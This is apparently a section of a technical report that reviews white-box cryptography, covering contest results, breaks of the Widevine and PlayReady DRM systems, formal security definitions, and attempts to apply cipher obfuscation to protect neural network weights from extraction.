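Some features of the contests make white-box programs look weaker than they are. Many entries were not serious attempts. Without the 37 plain AES programs, the share of 2017 entries that lasted over a day rises from 14% to 23%. The limits on size and speed ruled out some defences, and several of the strongest programs came close to the 20 MB limit. The AES contests also excluded external encodings. Entries could not rely on secure hardware or a server. Contestants received source code, whereas a vendor's customers normally get only machine code. Companies may also have kept their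 best designs out, because entering meant publishing the program.

Other features of the contests make the programs look stronger than they were. Prizes totaled $2,000 in both 2021 and 2024, and the top attacker in 2024 received $600, according to WhibOx (2024). Goubin and colleagues count only 194 players in 2017 and 63 in 2019, including designers. A strong program may have survived for weeks because only a handful of experts had time to work on it. A program's points also grew until somebody submitted its key, so an attacker who had the key and expected no competition could gain by waiting to submit it.

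The long survival times are therefore poor estimates of how long a program would last against a well-funded attacker. A stolen AI model could be worth far more than $600, and the thief would have no deadline. The contests are better evidence that secrecy alone does not prevent key extraction, since attackers broke all 265 entries, most of them quickly, without a description of any design.

Even a program that eventually fails may last long enough for the vendor to replace it with a different design. For this use, Alpírez Bock and Treff single out the 2017 runner-up, by Leandro Marin of the University of Murcia and Philips, for its combination of speed, small size and security. It lasted 12 days, which may be long enough to protect a payment key that the vendor can also replace, but not a model's weights.

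### Whether designs improved

The best AES program lasted 28 days in 2017 and 51 days in 2019. Goubin and colleagues also found that several 2019 entries lasted much longer than was usual in 2017, which they take as a sign of better techniques. But the same two people wrote the winning programs in both years. Fewer players also took part in 2019, so some of the increase may reflect less competition among attackers. However, attack methods improved over the same period, which makes the longer survival more impressive.

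Designs for ECDSA also seem to have improved, as the longest survival rose from 35 hours in 2021 to nearly five days in 2024. However, the 2024 rules were easier on designers, whose programs no longer had to give the same signature every time they signed the same digest. The drop from 51 days in 2019, when the target was AES, to 35 hours in 2021 does not mean that designers got worse, because they had been working on AES since 2002 and had almost no published work on ECDSA to build on.

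The IDEMIA team wrote the winning program in 2024. A team of mostly staff from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, came second. Each team broke the other's best program, and the BSI team broke all 46 entries that it had not written. Designers had learned to write programs that lasted days instead of hours, but the best attackers could still break them all.

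## Evidence from products in use

Companies kept buying white-box software after attackers had broken every published design. Vendors explained why at a 2016 workshop, described in Wong's *WhibOx part 4* (2016). One speaker was Mike Wiener of Irdeto, which had acquired Cloakware, the company behind the 2002 designs. Wiener counted those designs as the first of four generations. The second resisted the BGE attack but not DFA or DCA. The third resisted DFA and had "some success" against DCA. By 2016 the company had a fourth, as well as new attacks that it would not discuss. Wiener compared white-box software to the doors of people's homes, which are insecure, "and yet the world works". He said that clients needed protection immediately and could not wait for something better.

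In *White box crypto* (2017), Pascal Paillier of CryptoExperts told a French audience that nobody knew how to generate AES programs with proven resistance. But he said commercial products had long existed for DRM and pay television, and mobile payments had created an immediate need. Vendors and academic attackers therefore agreed on most of the facts about the ciphers.

The vendors' case depends on the protections around the cipher: a secret design, obfuscated code and a program locked to one device. A server that monitors each use of the key can also block suspicious ones. If an attacker defeats all of these, the vendor can still replace the program, which soon makes the break useless.

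### Software aging

Alpirez Bock and colleagues call this forced replacement "software aging". The vendor makes old versions stop working at regular intervals, hoping that each interval is shorter than the time an attack takes. They say the approach makes sense only for data of short-term interest, such as a live football broadcast, and that devices with irregular internet access are hard to update.

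The key to a live match is of little use to a thief who needs a week to extract it, because by then everyone knows the result. A white-box program much weaker than the 2017 contest winner, which took 28 days to break, would therefore be good enough. But the broadcaster needs a new design for the next match, not just a new key, because the thief can reuse what they learned from breaking this one.

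Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues, in *Security Reductions for White-Box Key-Storage in Mobile Payments*, set two conditions for relying on replacing old versions with new ones. Each version must resist automated attacks, and what an attacker learned from earlier versions must not help with the new one. They suggest building each version around a different cryptographic function. This is expensive because the vendor has to keep inventing designs at least as fast as attackers can understand them.

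Live television services do not always meet even the easier requirement of changing the key. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* reports tests of six live channels on the Polish service Canal+ Online. Each licence was valid for eight hours, but the channels used the same keys on 11 May 2024 as on 24 April. Satellite television replaces its keys every ten seconds, but key sharing has been a serious problem there too.

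### Widevine

Widevine, which Google acquired in 2010, protects video for Netflix, Disney+ and many other services. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) cites an estimate that more than 5 billion devices use it. The strongest security level, L1, decrypts video in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory neither the rest of the machine nor its owner is supposed to be able to read. The weakest level, L3, uses only software and delivers video below high definition.

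On 2 January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had "100% broken" L3 after "a few evenings of work". In his post, which appears in Android Police's *Google's Widevine L3 DRM* (2019), he wrote that he had used DFA to recover the original key from L3's white-box AES program, and that a free video tool could then decrypt the streams. Threatpost's *Researchers Compromise Netflix Content in Widevine DRM Hack* adds that he used Side-Channel Marvels, a free toolkit from the inventors of DCA. The automated method that had broken the public challenge programs also broke Google's private design.

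Buchanan published no working code, and Google fixed the problem. In October 2020 Tomer Hadad released a Chrome extension for Windows that contained an L3 private key. Hadad said he had extracted the key by applying "mathematical tricks" to a white-box program from the vendor Arxan. That program protected RSA, a public-key algorithm, whereas Buchanan had described AES. Buchanan released too little to show whether Google had changed its design between the two attacks or used different designs on Linux and Windows.

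In *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020), Google told KrebsOnSecurity that it was updating the software with "the latest advancements in code protection". Hadad replied that the flaw was inevitable in software and was the reason L3 did not offer the best picture quality. In November Google sent GitHub a legal demand to remove the extension and all copies. Patat and colleagues take the demand as proof that Google still cared about L3's security.

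In their own study, the researchers recovered the L3 root key from a Nexus 5, an old Android phone. With this key, an attacker can derive the keys for any video that L3 protects. The code was heavily obfuscated, but the researchers did not have to untangle it because the program left a readable copy of the key in memory. A stronger white-box cipher would not have prevented this. Google gave their report its highest priority, issued a patch and credited them publicly.

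The break mattered even though the phone was old, because many streaming apps still ran on it and every L3 device receives the same keys for a given film. An attacker can therefore play a film on an outdated phone to get keys that also unlock the copies sent to newer ones. Even after replacing the software on most devices, a service would have to stop supporting customers with old phones to close this gap.

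### PlayReady

Microsoft's PlayReady does a similar job on Windows, where its software-only version relies on white-box cryptography and code obfuscation. Adam Gowdiak, who runs the Polish research lab Security Explorations, studied it for about nine months, after six months on a related project in 2022. Security Explorations says Microsoft had spent ten years and more than $1 billion on the technology.

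In spring 2024 Gowdiak showed he could extract the keys to films from Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max, Canal+ Online and Sky Showtime. He used such keys to decrypt high-definition films from Canal+. In *Microsoft PlayReady white-box cryptography weakness*, Gowdiak (2024) announced a second attack, which recovered keys from the white-box data itself. He also obtained the private keys that identify a PlayReady player to the streaming services. With these private keys, a program running outside Windows can request film keys as if it were a genuine player.

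None of the five services publicly confirmed that the keys were real. But each licence carries a digital signature, and the key for checking it arrives in the same encrypted package as the film's key. Gowdiak extracted both keys and found that the signatures matched for all five services, which is strong evidence that the attack worked.

A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services*) that the problem affected "a subset of content" and that the company was working with partners to address it. Amazon said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the technique against Prime Video. Gowdiak at first refused to give Microsoft the details without a commercial agreement, but he handed over the full research for free in November 2024, two weeks before publishing a technical description.

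His attacks still worked that month. One of them depended on a hidden constant that was the same on every Windows 10 machine he tested. It was in a version from August 2022 and was still there in October 2025, after the last regular Windows 10 update. Microsoft had been updating the system throughout those three years, so it could have replaced the constant but did not. Gowdiak had a commercial grievance against Microsoft and mostly stopped following its fixes in March 2025, so his account may leave out improvements elsewhere.

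Revoking a stolen identity also achieved little. In 2022 Gowdiak extracted an identity from a Canal+ set-top box, and it was revoked two years after he notified Microsoft. He got his tool working again in less than an hour by giving it an identity from a Windows PC, which the Canal+ server accepted.

### Mobile payments

Host card emulation lets an Android phone act as a contactless bank card using only software. The payment app stores encrypted credentials, which a white-box program can decrypt when the owner pays. According to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, Mastercard requires white-box cryptography for the advanced level of its security guidelines. EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, suggests it.

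A phone's payment credentials are worth much less than a film key. The phone holds a token in place of the real card details, and GlobalPlatform's *Host Card Emulation* explains that the token works only in limited circumstances. Fehr (2018) describes Android's limited-use keys, which a server replenishes over the internet. According to an industry article on Finextra, the server can also consider the phone's location before issuing more. A thief who steals a key can therefore use it only until it reaches its limit, and the bank can decline a suspicious payment in the meantime. A film service cannot limit its loss this way, because anyone who decrypts a film can keep the decrypted copy.

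The thief also has to get the key or a working copy of the app off the phone, because contactless payment works only close to a shop's reader. Malware alone can alter a payment the owner is making but cannot start one somewhere else. Mastercard's guidelines recommend tying the app at least to a fingerprint of the device, such as its serial number. For the advanced level, they suggest Android's key store, which can use the phone's secure hardware to sign each new request. These measures don't stop a relay attack, in which someone forwards genuine messages between the phone and a distant reader, so banks need other checks, such as comparing the phone's location with the reader's.

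Micallef (2018) modelled a payment app based on Visa's requirements and concluded that even short-lived keys need safe storage on the phone, and that moving data to the cloud does not necessarily remove the risk of theft. Small losses per phone could add up if the same malware infected many phones.

Buyers of payment software can now consider certification as well as the vendor's claims. At the 2016 workshop, a speaker complained that no certification existed for white-box products. EMVCo introduced an evaluation scheme for software-based payments in 2018 and has since issued more than 100 certificates, including one for a white-box toolkit sold by the company PACE. According to The Paypers' *PACE's White-Box Works receives certification from EMVCo*, certified products must pass a new evaluation every year. This requirement puts some pressure on vendors to keep up with new attacks.

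The evaluations are fairly demanding. Keysight's *EMVCo SBMP certification* says that the laboratory's staff read the product's source code and design documents, including those for any white-box cryptography, before attacking it. But the laboratory sends its report to EMVCo, and EMVCo's *Software-Based Mobile Payment Evaluation Process* explains that even the certificate is listed publicly only if the vendor wants it to be. Outsiders can see that a listed product passed, but not how long it resisted attack or which products failed.

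### Why commercial survival is weak evidence

Attackers do not always publish what they find. Buchanan withheld the details of his attack, as did a second team that broke Widevine in 2019, and pirates have even more reason for secrecy. The law has also discouraged research. Patat and colleagues explain that US copyright law prohibited reverse engineering of DRM systems until the authorities widened the exemptions for security researchers in October 2018. By 2016, researchers had faced more than fifty court cases. Bos and Michiels did not try DCA on commercial products, because they knew of no company that had published one as a challenge.

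Published cases also exaggerate how often products fail, because researchers have little to publish when they can't break a product, and they tend to choose famous targets. The breaks of Widevine and PlayReady therefore don't show what share of commercial products could be broken, but they do show that individuals and small teams extracted keys despite secret designs, obfuscation and large budgets.

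Sales are an even poorer guide to strength. More than seven years after Buchanan's announcement, Widevine is still the most widely used DRM system, and on desktop computers it runs entirely in software (Roudot and Sabt, 2026). In December 2024 the streaming-device maker Roku said it would drop PlayReady in the Americas and told developers to move to Widevine. Security Explorations could not tell whether Roku had lost confidence in PlayReady or preferred Widevine because Widevine is royalty-free. L3 probably survived because a leaked low-quality copy costs a studio little, not because the key was hard to find.

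### When weak hiding was good enough

Mobile payments are the best case for the vendors. A stolen key gives access to little money and soon expires, and the thief must go through a server that can refuse the transaction. The white-box program only has to delay the thief until one of these limits takes effect. For a football match, the program only has to hold until the match ends, provided that the broadcaster changes the design often enough that attackers can't reuse what they learned from earlier versions.

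Widevine L3 had no comparable time limit, but Google limited what a thief could gain by reserving higher-quality video for devices with secure hardware. The software-only version of PlayReady protected high-definition films, which keep their value for years, and one subscriber with an extracted key could supply everyone else. A stolen AI model that can run offline is more like those films than like a payment token, unless its developer can quickly make its weights obsolete. If neither the lifetime nor the value of a stolen secret is limited, security depends on keeping it hidden, which Widevine L3 and software-only PlayReady failed to do.

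## What definitions and proofs allow

Breaking individual white-box programs, however many, doesn't prove that every possible one can be broken. To settle the question, cryptographers have to define exactly what a white-box program should achieve, then prove that some program achieves it or that none can. In 2013 Cécile Delerablée, Tancrède Lepoint, Pascal Paillier and Matthieu Rivain defined four such goals, which Chakraborti's *Security in the White-box Setting* compares with later versions.

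### Four goals

Each goal is defined as a game. A public generator turns a secret key and some random numbers into a program, which the attacker receives. In harder versions, the attacker can also request decryptions of chosen messages or more programs made from the same key, which customers could get by comparing their copies. The generator meets the goal if no attacker with a stated amount of computing time has more than a stated, very small probability of winning.

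- Unbreakability is resistance to key extraction. The attacker wins by naming the key.
- One-wayness applies to a program that encrypts. The attacker receives an encrypted random message and wins by recovering the message.
- Incompressibility depends on a size λ and an error rate δ. The attacker wins by writing a program smaller than λ that gives wrong answers on at most a fraction δ of inputs.
- Traceability applies when every customer gets a slightly different program. A group of customers combine theirs into a pirate version, and they win if the vendor can't identify any of them from it.

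A program that fails unbreakability fails the other three goals as well. Someone who has extracted the key can decrypt messages, write a standard program of a few kilobytes, or write one with no trace of any customer in it. (For incompressibility, this assumes that λ is larger than the standard program.)

The reverse does not hold. A program that encrypts with an ordinary RSA public key is one-way and does not contain the private key, but it is tiny and identical for every customer, so it is neither usefully incompressible nor traceable. By contrast, the program for SPNbox, a cipher from 2016, is a large table that nobody knows how to shrink, but Chakraborti notes that it is not one-way, since anyone who holds the program can read the table backwards and decrypt.

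One example from 2013 is both one-way and incompressible. RSA encrypts a message m by computing m^e in a number system where adding a secret number ω to the exponent changes nothing. The generator picks a huge random r and gives the customer only

f = e + r·ω

The program computes m^f, which equals m^e, and f can be as long as the designer likes. Anyone who found a shorter exponent with the same effect could subtract it from f and get a multiple of ω, which is enough to break RSA. The proof covers only compressed programs that work by multiplying elements of this number system. Rivain (2017), in the talk *White-Box Cryptography*, calls the construction a toy example. It is also very slow, since a one-gigabyte exponent would require at least 8 billion multiplications per message.

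To make leaked copies traceable, the vendor picks a secret numbered list of inputs and makes customer i's program give wrong answers on the first i of them. If customer 5 leaks a copy, it fails on inputs 1 to 5 and works from input 6 onwards. The vendor can find that boundary among a million customers in about 20 steps, each of which tests the copy repeatedly. The method also catches at least one member of a group that pools its programs. But the proof assumes that the program hides the correct answers for the inputs it gets wrong, which is the kind of protection that white-box designers have struggled to provide.

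### What Barak and colleagues proved

A much stronger goal is the virtual black box. A protected program O(P) meets it if an attacker can efficiently compute nothing from the code of O(P) that they could not also have computed with black-box access to P. Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S, with only black-box access, such that

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

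for some negligible ε. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

Rivain illustrates the argument with a short program that contains two random 128-bit secrets, s₁ and s₂. It takes a password and another program as input, and follows three rules:

1. If the password is s₁, output s₂.
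2. Otherwise, run the submitted program with s₁ as its password. If the result is s₂, output s₁.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

A black-box attacker will see only zeros, because getting any other output requires guessing a 128-bit number. A white-box attacker can give the program a copy of its own code as input. The copy passes the test in the second rule, so the program outputs s₁. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated version has to follow the same rules.

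Barak and colleagues went beyond this example by constructing programs whose entire source code an attacker can recover from any working version. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptography requires. Their result also covers methods that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. They built encryption schemes that are secure against black-box attackers but reveal the key to anyone who holds a program that encrypts with it.

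Muir warns that people sometimes incorrectly cite this work as proof that white-box cryptography is impossible. Barak and colleagues needed only one family of programs on which every obfuscation method fails to show that no method works for every program. They call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether obfuscation is possible for a narrower class that includes useful programs. Muir knows of no evidence that common ciphers belong to the family that nobody can obfuscate.

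Rivain agrees that the theorem does not apply to AES. The lookup table that Chow and colleagues considered in 2002 is a virtual black box, though it is far too big to store. Rivain adds that a compact version "could be impossible to achieve", but nobody has proved this. The theorem rules out a universal tool, so a vendor who claims to turn any software into a virtual black box is wrong.

Even a virtual black box would not prevent code lifting, as Alpirez Bock and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper. Cryptographers have since shown how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker general guarantee, but with cautious settings it could take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*. This weaker guarantee also may not protect an AES key, because it only requires that equal-sized programs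 with the same behavior look alike after obfuscation. Rivain notes that a tool that extracted the key and printed a standard AES program would meet this requirement.

### Ciphers made from large tables

Designers who don't need AES itself can invent a cipher that is easier to protect. In 2014 Alex Biryukov, Charles Bouillaguet and Dmitry Khovratovich proposed ASASA, named after its alternating secret layers of affine maps (A) and S-boxes (S). The customer would receive large tables that combined these layers and would have to separate the layers to find a smaller program. Chakraborti reports that other researchers broke this version within a year. They also broke a more ambitious one that was supposed to be one-way. Bogdanov and Isobe (2015), in *White-box Cryptography Revisited*, add that even nine layers seem too few, and that the 2002 designs amount to three.

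Bogdanov and Isobe built their own cipher, SPACE, without hidden layers. Its table consists of ordinary AES results. In the 16-bit version, the designer takes every 16-bit number x, puts 112 zeros in front of it, encrypts the block with AES-128 under a secret key K and keeps most of the output:

F(x) = the first 112 bits of AES_K(0…0 ‖ x)

The lookup table has 65,536 entries of 14 bytes each, or 918 kilobytes in total. The program encrypts a 128-bit message in 128 rounds. In each round, it looks up the first 16 bits in the table, XORs the result and the round number into the other 112 bits, and moves the first 16 bits to the end.

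A white-box attacker can read the whole table, but it contains only AES inputs and parts of the matching outputs. To find K from these, the attacker would have to break AES in the black-box setting. Bogdanov and Isobe can therefore prove that extracting the key from SPACE is at least as hard as this well-studied problem. The program never runs AES on the customer's machine, so there is no computation involving K to attack with DCA or DFA.

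However, an attacker with the table can encrypt and decrypt without K, because the same lookups compute and undo each round. The designers therefore measure how much of the table an attacker must copy. A program is (M, Z)-space hard if nobody with less than M of its code or tables can encrypt or decrypt a random message with probability above 2^−Z.

A thief who has a quarter of the table's entries has a 1/4 chance of holding the one needed in each round, so the chance of getting through 64 rounds is (1/4)^64, or 2^−128. Bogdanov and Isobe doubled the number of rounds to 128 for safety and claim (T/4, 128)-space hardness, where T is the size of the table. The protection weakens as the thief's copy becomes more complete. By the same formula, a thief with 90% of the 16-bit version's table could process about one message in 700,000, and one with 99% could process more than a quarter of them.

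| Version | Table size (T) | T/4 | Suitable storage | Estimated processor cycles per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE-8 | 3.84 KB | 0.96 KB | Small cache | 93 |
| SPACE-16 | 918 KB | 230 KB | Large cache | 240 |
| SPACE-24 | 218 MB | 55 MB | Main memory | 800 |
| SPACE-32 | 51.5 GB | 12.9 GB | Disk | 8,000 |

SPACE-16 is about 23 times faster than the 2002 AES program, which is similar in size. But it is a different cipher, so it can't be used in a system that requires AES.

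The space-hardness figures are less certain than the result on key extraction. They come from the simplest attack, and Bogdanov and Isobe say they should be read as upper limits on the true hardness. In 2016 Pierre-Alain Fouque and co-workers proved incompressibility for their own table-based designs. They also claimed a stronger property, that someone with a partial copy could not tell which of two messages had been encrypted. *On Provable White-Box Security in the Strong Incompressibility Model* refuted their claim that this would hold with any conventional encryption scheme. Fouque's team then found a proof for one construction, but it relies on an idealised model of a hash function.

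Size is also a limited defence against copying. Over a 100-megabit connection, a customer could send the largest SPACE table to a friend in about 70 minutes. Size works better against malware, especially on an isolated network with only a narrow link to the outside. Even there, malware that leaks a little each day will eventually send the whole table.

Designers have tried to stop such slow leaks by regularly replacing the table without changing what the cipher does, so that pieces of old tables become useless. They call this property longevity. Yoroi, a 2021 cipher, was supposed to have it, but Chakraborti says researchers broke it within a year because old tables revealed information about new ones.

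Chakraborti, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *EWEMrl*, present what they call the first updatable white-box cipher. It builds on a design in *WEM* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2017) that alternates secret tables with public scrambling steps. Their longevity claim covers malware that can only read the table and must decide in advance which parts to read. It doesn't cover customers who control their own machines and can copy every new table in full.

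These definitions also don't cover an attacker who changes the table. Alam, Chakraborti and colleagues studied malware that corrupts up to a quarter of the entries and leaves the rest of the program alone, in *On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers* (August 2026). The program keeps running, but its encrypted messages become easier to read. When the attacker could choose which entries to change and their new values, the chance of recovering a message was 2^−8, or one in 256, for SPACE and a similar cipher called Galaxy. An attacker who only stole a quarter of SPACE's table was supposed to have a chance of no more than 2^−128. WEM remained highly secure in all of the tests, and the researchers expect the same of SPNbox. They also propose a software check that detects most such changes, though an attacker with full control of the machine could presumably remove it.

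### Proofs that rely on hardware

Alpirez Bock and colleagues formally defined hardware-binding. In their definition, the attacker has the whole program but no access to the device it is tied to, and wins by producing a valid encrypted message. They also showed that a device can make protection possible where software alone can't. Using ideas from Barak and colleagues, they constructed an artificial encryption scheme that is secure against black-box attackers, but anyone who holds an ordinary program for it can recover the key. The same scheme can be secure when bound to hardware, probably because the attack runs a copy of the program as a test, and a hardware-bound copy does not work without its device.

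Some of the same researchers had already shown how to turn any symmetric encryption scheme into a hardware-bound one. Their construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, so it shows that hardware-binding is possible but not that it is practical. They have no similar result for application-binding.

*OBSCURE* (Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that people can already run. It calls purely software-based obfuscation "either insecure or infeasible in practice". Aleksei Udovenko, a designer of the 2017 WhibOx winner, and Matthieu Rivain, who helped break it, both co-wrote the paper.

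OBSCURE requires a secure element, which is a small tamper-proof chip. The vendor's software divides a program into short groups of instructions and encrypts them. To run a group, the customer's computer sends it to the chip along with its encrypted inputs. The chip decrypts everything, does the calculation, encrypts the results and returns them for use in later steps. Labels tie each value to its place in the program and to the current run, so an attacker can't rearrange the groups or mix values from different runs. The chip stores only its keys between requests and needs less than 1.3 kilobytes of working memory, not counting its encryption functions.

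If the chip is tamper-proof and the encryption is sound, the result is provably a virtual black box. This is consistent with Barak and colleagues' theorem, which is about programs that run without such hardware. Mercadier and colleagues argue that a simple, separate chip is easier to secure than a TEE, which is more complex and shares resources with the main processor.

The scheme can also provide the protection that traceability requires. Mercadier and colleagues wrote an AES decryption program that flips one bit of its answer on a tiny, secret set of inputs that differs for each customer. They estimate that this program, protected with OBSCURE, would take 0.8 to 1 second to decrypt a block on a 120 MHz chip. Ordinary AES with the same protection would take 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, at least 30,000 times the 13 microseconds that a fast unprotected version takes.

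Mercadier and colleagues suggest using OBSCURE to protect trained neural networks. They tested it on a network of about 150,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, hiding the weights but not the network's layout, which takes less computation than hiding both. They estimate that processing one image would take 36.7 seconds. A chip that handled more instructions per request would not help, because each neuron depends on the results of every neuron in the previous layer, and most of the work is passing encrypted values back and forth. At the same rate, a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take about 20 days to produce one word or part of a word. The chip would have to be more than a million times faster to produce one every second or two.

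The published breaks are therefore evidence against one family of methods, those that disguise a standard cipher in ordinary software without a proof of security. No theorem shows that every other method must fail. But the methods that have proofs protect a large table instead of a short key, need trusted hardware, or are too slow to use. When the program is a neural network, OBSCURE both needs trusted hardware and is too slow to use.

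## Experiments that apply the same idea to neural network weights

The cancelling encodings of the 2002 cipher designs can be applied to a neural network with a few lines of algebra. Since about 2020, researchers and at least one cipher-protection company have tried this and related ideas, often using trusted hardware. Other researchers have already broken several of the resulting schemes.

### Encodings on weight matrices

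Take the two-layer network W₂·f(W₁·x) and suppose that f is ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The developer picks a secret permutation P, which reorders the neurons, and a secret diagonal matrix D, which multiplies each neuron's value by its own positive number. The customer receives

W₁′ = P·D·W₁ and W₂′ = W₂·D⁻¹·P⁻¹

Multiplying a number by a positive constant before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards, and the order of the neurons makes no difference because ReLU treats them all alike. Therefore f(P·D·z) = P·D·f(z), and

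W₂′·f(W₁′·x) = W₂·D⁻¹·P⁻¹·P·D·f(W₁·x) = W₂·f(W₁·x)

Researchers who extract models through queries know that positive rescalings of neurons can move through a ReLU network without changing the function it computes, as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes.

In a network with two neurons, let W₁ have the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and let W₂ be (1, 2). The input (2, 1) gives the neurons the values 4 and 5, so the output is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. The developer multiplies the first row of W₁ by 2 and the second by 5, divides the matching entries of W₂ by the same numbers, and then swaps the two neurons. W₁′ now has the rows (15, −5) and (2, 4), and W₂′ is (0.4, 0.5). The same input gives the neurons the values 25 and 8, and the output is still 0.4 × 25 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. With the input (1, 4), the original second neuron has the value −1, which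 ReLU turns into zero, and both versions output 9.

An encoding that mixed the neurons would give wrong answers. If the developer added the second neuron's value to the first before ReLU and subtracted it afterwards, the input (1, 4) would produce 8 instead of 9.

The same limit holds for networks of any size. A reversible matrix A can pass through ReLU only if some matrix B satisfies f(A·z) = B·f(z) for every z. Three choices of z determine what A can be:

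1. Let z be −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then f(z) is zero, so ReLU must turn the negative of A's column j into zeros. Column j therefore has no negative entries.
2. Let z be 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Column j of A must then equal column j of B, so A and B are the same matrix.
3. Let z be 1 in position i and −1 in position j. If a row of A has the entries aᵢ and aⱼ in those positions, then max(aᵢ − aⱼ, 0) must equal aᵢ. This is impossible if both entries are positive.

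Each row of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is reversible, each row and column must have exactly one, so A is a permutation combined with a positive scaling. Smoother functions such as GELU, which many language models use, allow only the permutation.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) compares ReLU to the S-box because each is the only nonlinear part of its system. But the 2002 design replaced the S-box with rewritten tables that could incorporate almost any relabelling of a 4-bit value. Here ReLU remains an ordinary public operation, which limits which encodings can be used.

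A layer with 768 neurons still has 768!, or about 2^6259, possible orderings to use as encodings. As with the cipher tables, having this many is little evidence of security. An attacker may not need to undo the encoding, because W₁′ and W₂′ are themselves a working set of weights that anyone can copy, run and fine-tune. Serious designs therefore keep part of the decoding away from the customer, usually in a TEE.

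Even then, an attacker can often undo the encoding by comparing it with a public model. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the weights only slightly. Suppose that in the example the public model's first matrix had the rows (1.1, 1.9) and (2.9, −1.1). The attacker compares the rows' directions using the cosine, which is 1 when two rows point the same way. The encoded row (15, −5) has a cosine of 0.999 with the second public row and 0.20 with the first. The encoded row (2, 4) has a cosine of 0.998 with the first public row and 0.10 with the second, so the attacker can tell that the rows were swapped. Shrinking each encoded row to the length of its public match gives (2.94, −0.98) and (0.98, 1.96), which are within 2% of the private weights.

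### A patent application from the cipher industry

Cryptography Research, a security company in San Jose, applied for a patent that applies cipher protections to neural networks more directly. *Protection Of Neural Networks By Obfuscation Of Neural Network Architecture* (Marson, Hamburg and Handschuh, 2022) describes how to hide each neuron's weights among dummy ones. The software stacks the real weights with rows of random numbers and multiplies the result by a secret masking matrix. Running the neuron then gives a list of masked values, Z.

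Multiplying Z by a secret vector U would recover the neuron's true value, but computing U·Z as a separate step would leave that value visible in memory. The software instead merges U into the activation function and computes f(U·Z) as one operation, much as the 2002 design merged the key addition with the S-box. Because this changes the activation function, the limit on what can pass through ReLU does not apply. Marson and colleagues also propose adding dummy neurons and whole dummy layers, and changing the masks regularly.

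The application mentions reverse engineering, but the attack it describes in most detail is a grey-box attack using electrical or electromagnetic signals from the chip. A white-box attacker could instead run one neuron alone, as the BGE attack does with a cipher round. If the neuron's inputs and output are unmasked, the attacker picks inputs that make the output positive, raises one input slightly, and divides the change in output by the change in input to get the weight. A neuron with 1,000 inputs would take 1,001 runs, however many dummy rows the software used. If the output were secretly scaled, the recovered weights would still be correct up to a constant factor, which is good enough for a working copy.

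### Publishing weights in an altered form

TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, uses no trusted hardware. Its designers wanted to let people run a language model on their own machines, but up to eight times more slowly than normal and without being able to fine-tune it. In each block of the model, the developer replaces the second matrix of a two-layer network with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point using the function's value, slope and higher derivatives at that point.

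Take one neuron with a bias b (a learned constant added to its input), an activation function g and a weight w that connects it to one output. Apart from an added constant in the n = 0 term, the developer publishes

θₙ = w · g⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n! for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on

where g⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of g and z₀ is a published midpoint. For an input z, the customer's software adds up the terms θₙ·(z − z₀)ⁿ to get the neuron's contribution to the output. Neither w nor b appears on its own.

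Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, broke the scheme by dividing one coefficient by another. For example,

θ₁ / (2·θ₂) = g′(z₀ + b) / g″(z₀ + b)

The weight w cancels, leaving b as the only unknown. Since g is public, a standard numerical method finds b, and any one coefficient then gives w. The BGE attack starts similarly, by combining two lists so that their shared unknowns cancel.

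The researchers tested six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They recovered 99.76% to 100% of the weights that TaylorMLP had hidden, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the true value. Rounding errors explain most of the misses. For the largest model, the attack recovered 2.8 billion weights in less than ten minutes on a 20-core computer without a graphics processor. Renting a similar machine for that long would cost about $0.22.

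TaylorMLP has no key, so its security depended entirely on the transformation being hard to reverse. Its designers measured accuracy and speed and argued that fine-tuning was infeasible, but they did not define security formally. Yang and colleagues propose three definitions, each written as a game, as cryptographers did for white-box programs in 2013. The attacker wins by recovering the weights, by getting the model's answers with less computation than the released version requires, or by telling which of two known sets of weights a release came from. An efficient attack that recovers the weights wins all three games. They think resistance to weight recovery alone would be of little practical use, because an attacker might speed up the released model without finding the original weights.

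### Scrambled weights outside a TEE

Putting the whole model in a TEE would hide the weights, but most TEEs cannot use the graphics processor (GPU), and running everything inside one can make a model up to 50 times slower. Many designs therefore split the work. The GPU does the large matrix multiplications with scrambled weights, which the attacker can read. The TEE stores the secret used for scrambling, restores each result and does the small nonlinear steps.

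Early designers left some layers unscrambled outside the TEE because they assumed those layers were unimportant. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was unsafe. It proposed separating a model's private parts from its public ones before training the private parts, then keeping the private parts inside the TEE. Later designers scrambled everything that left the TEE.

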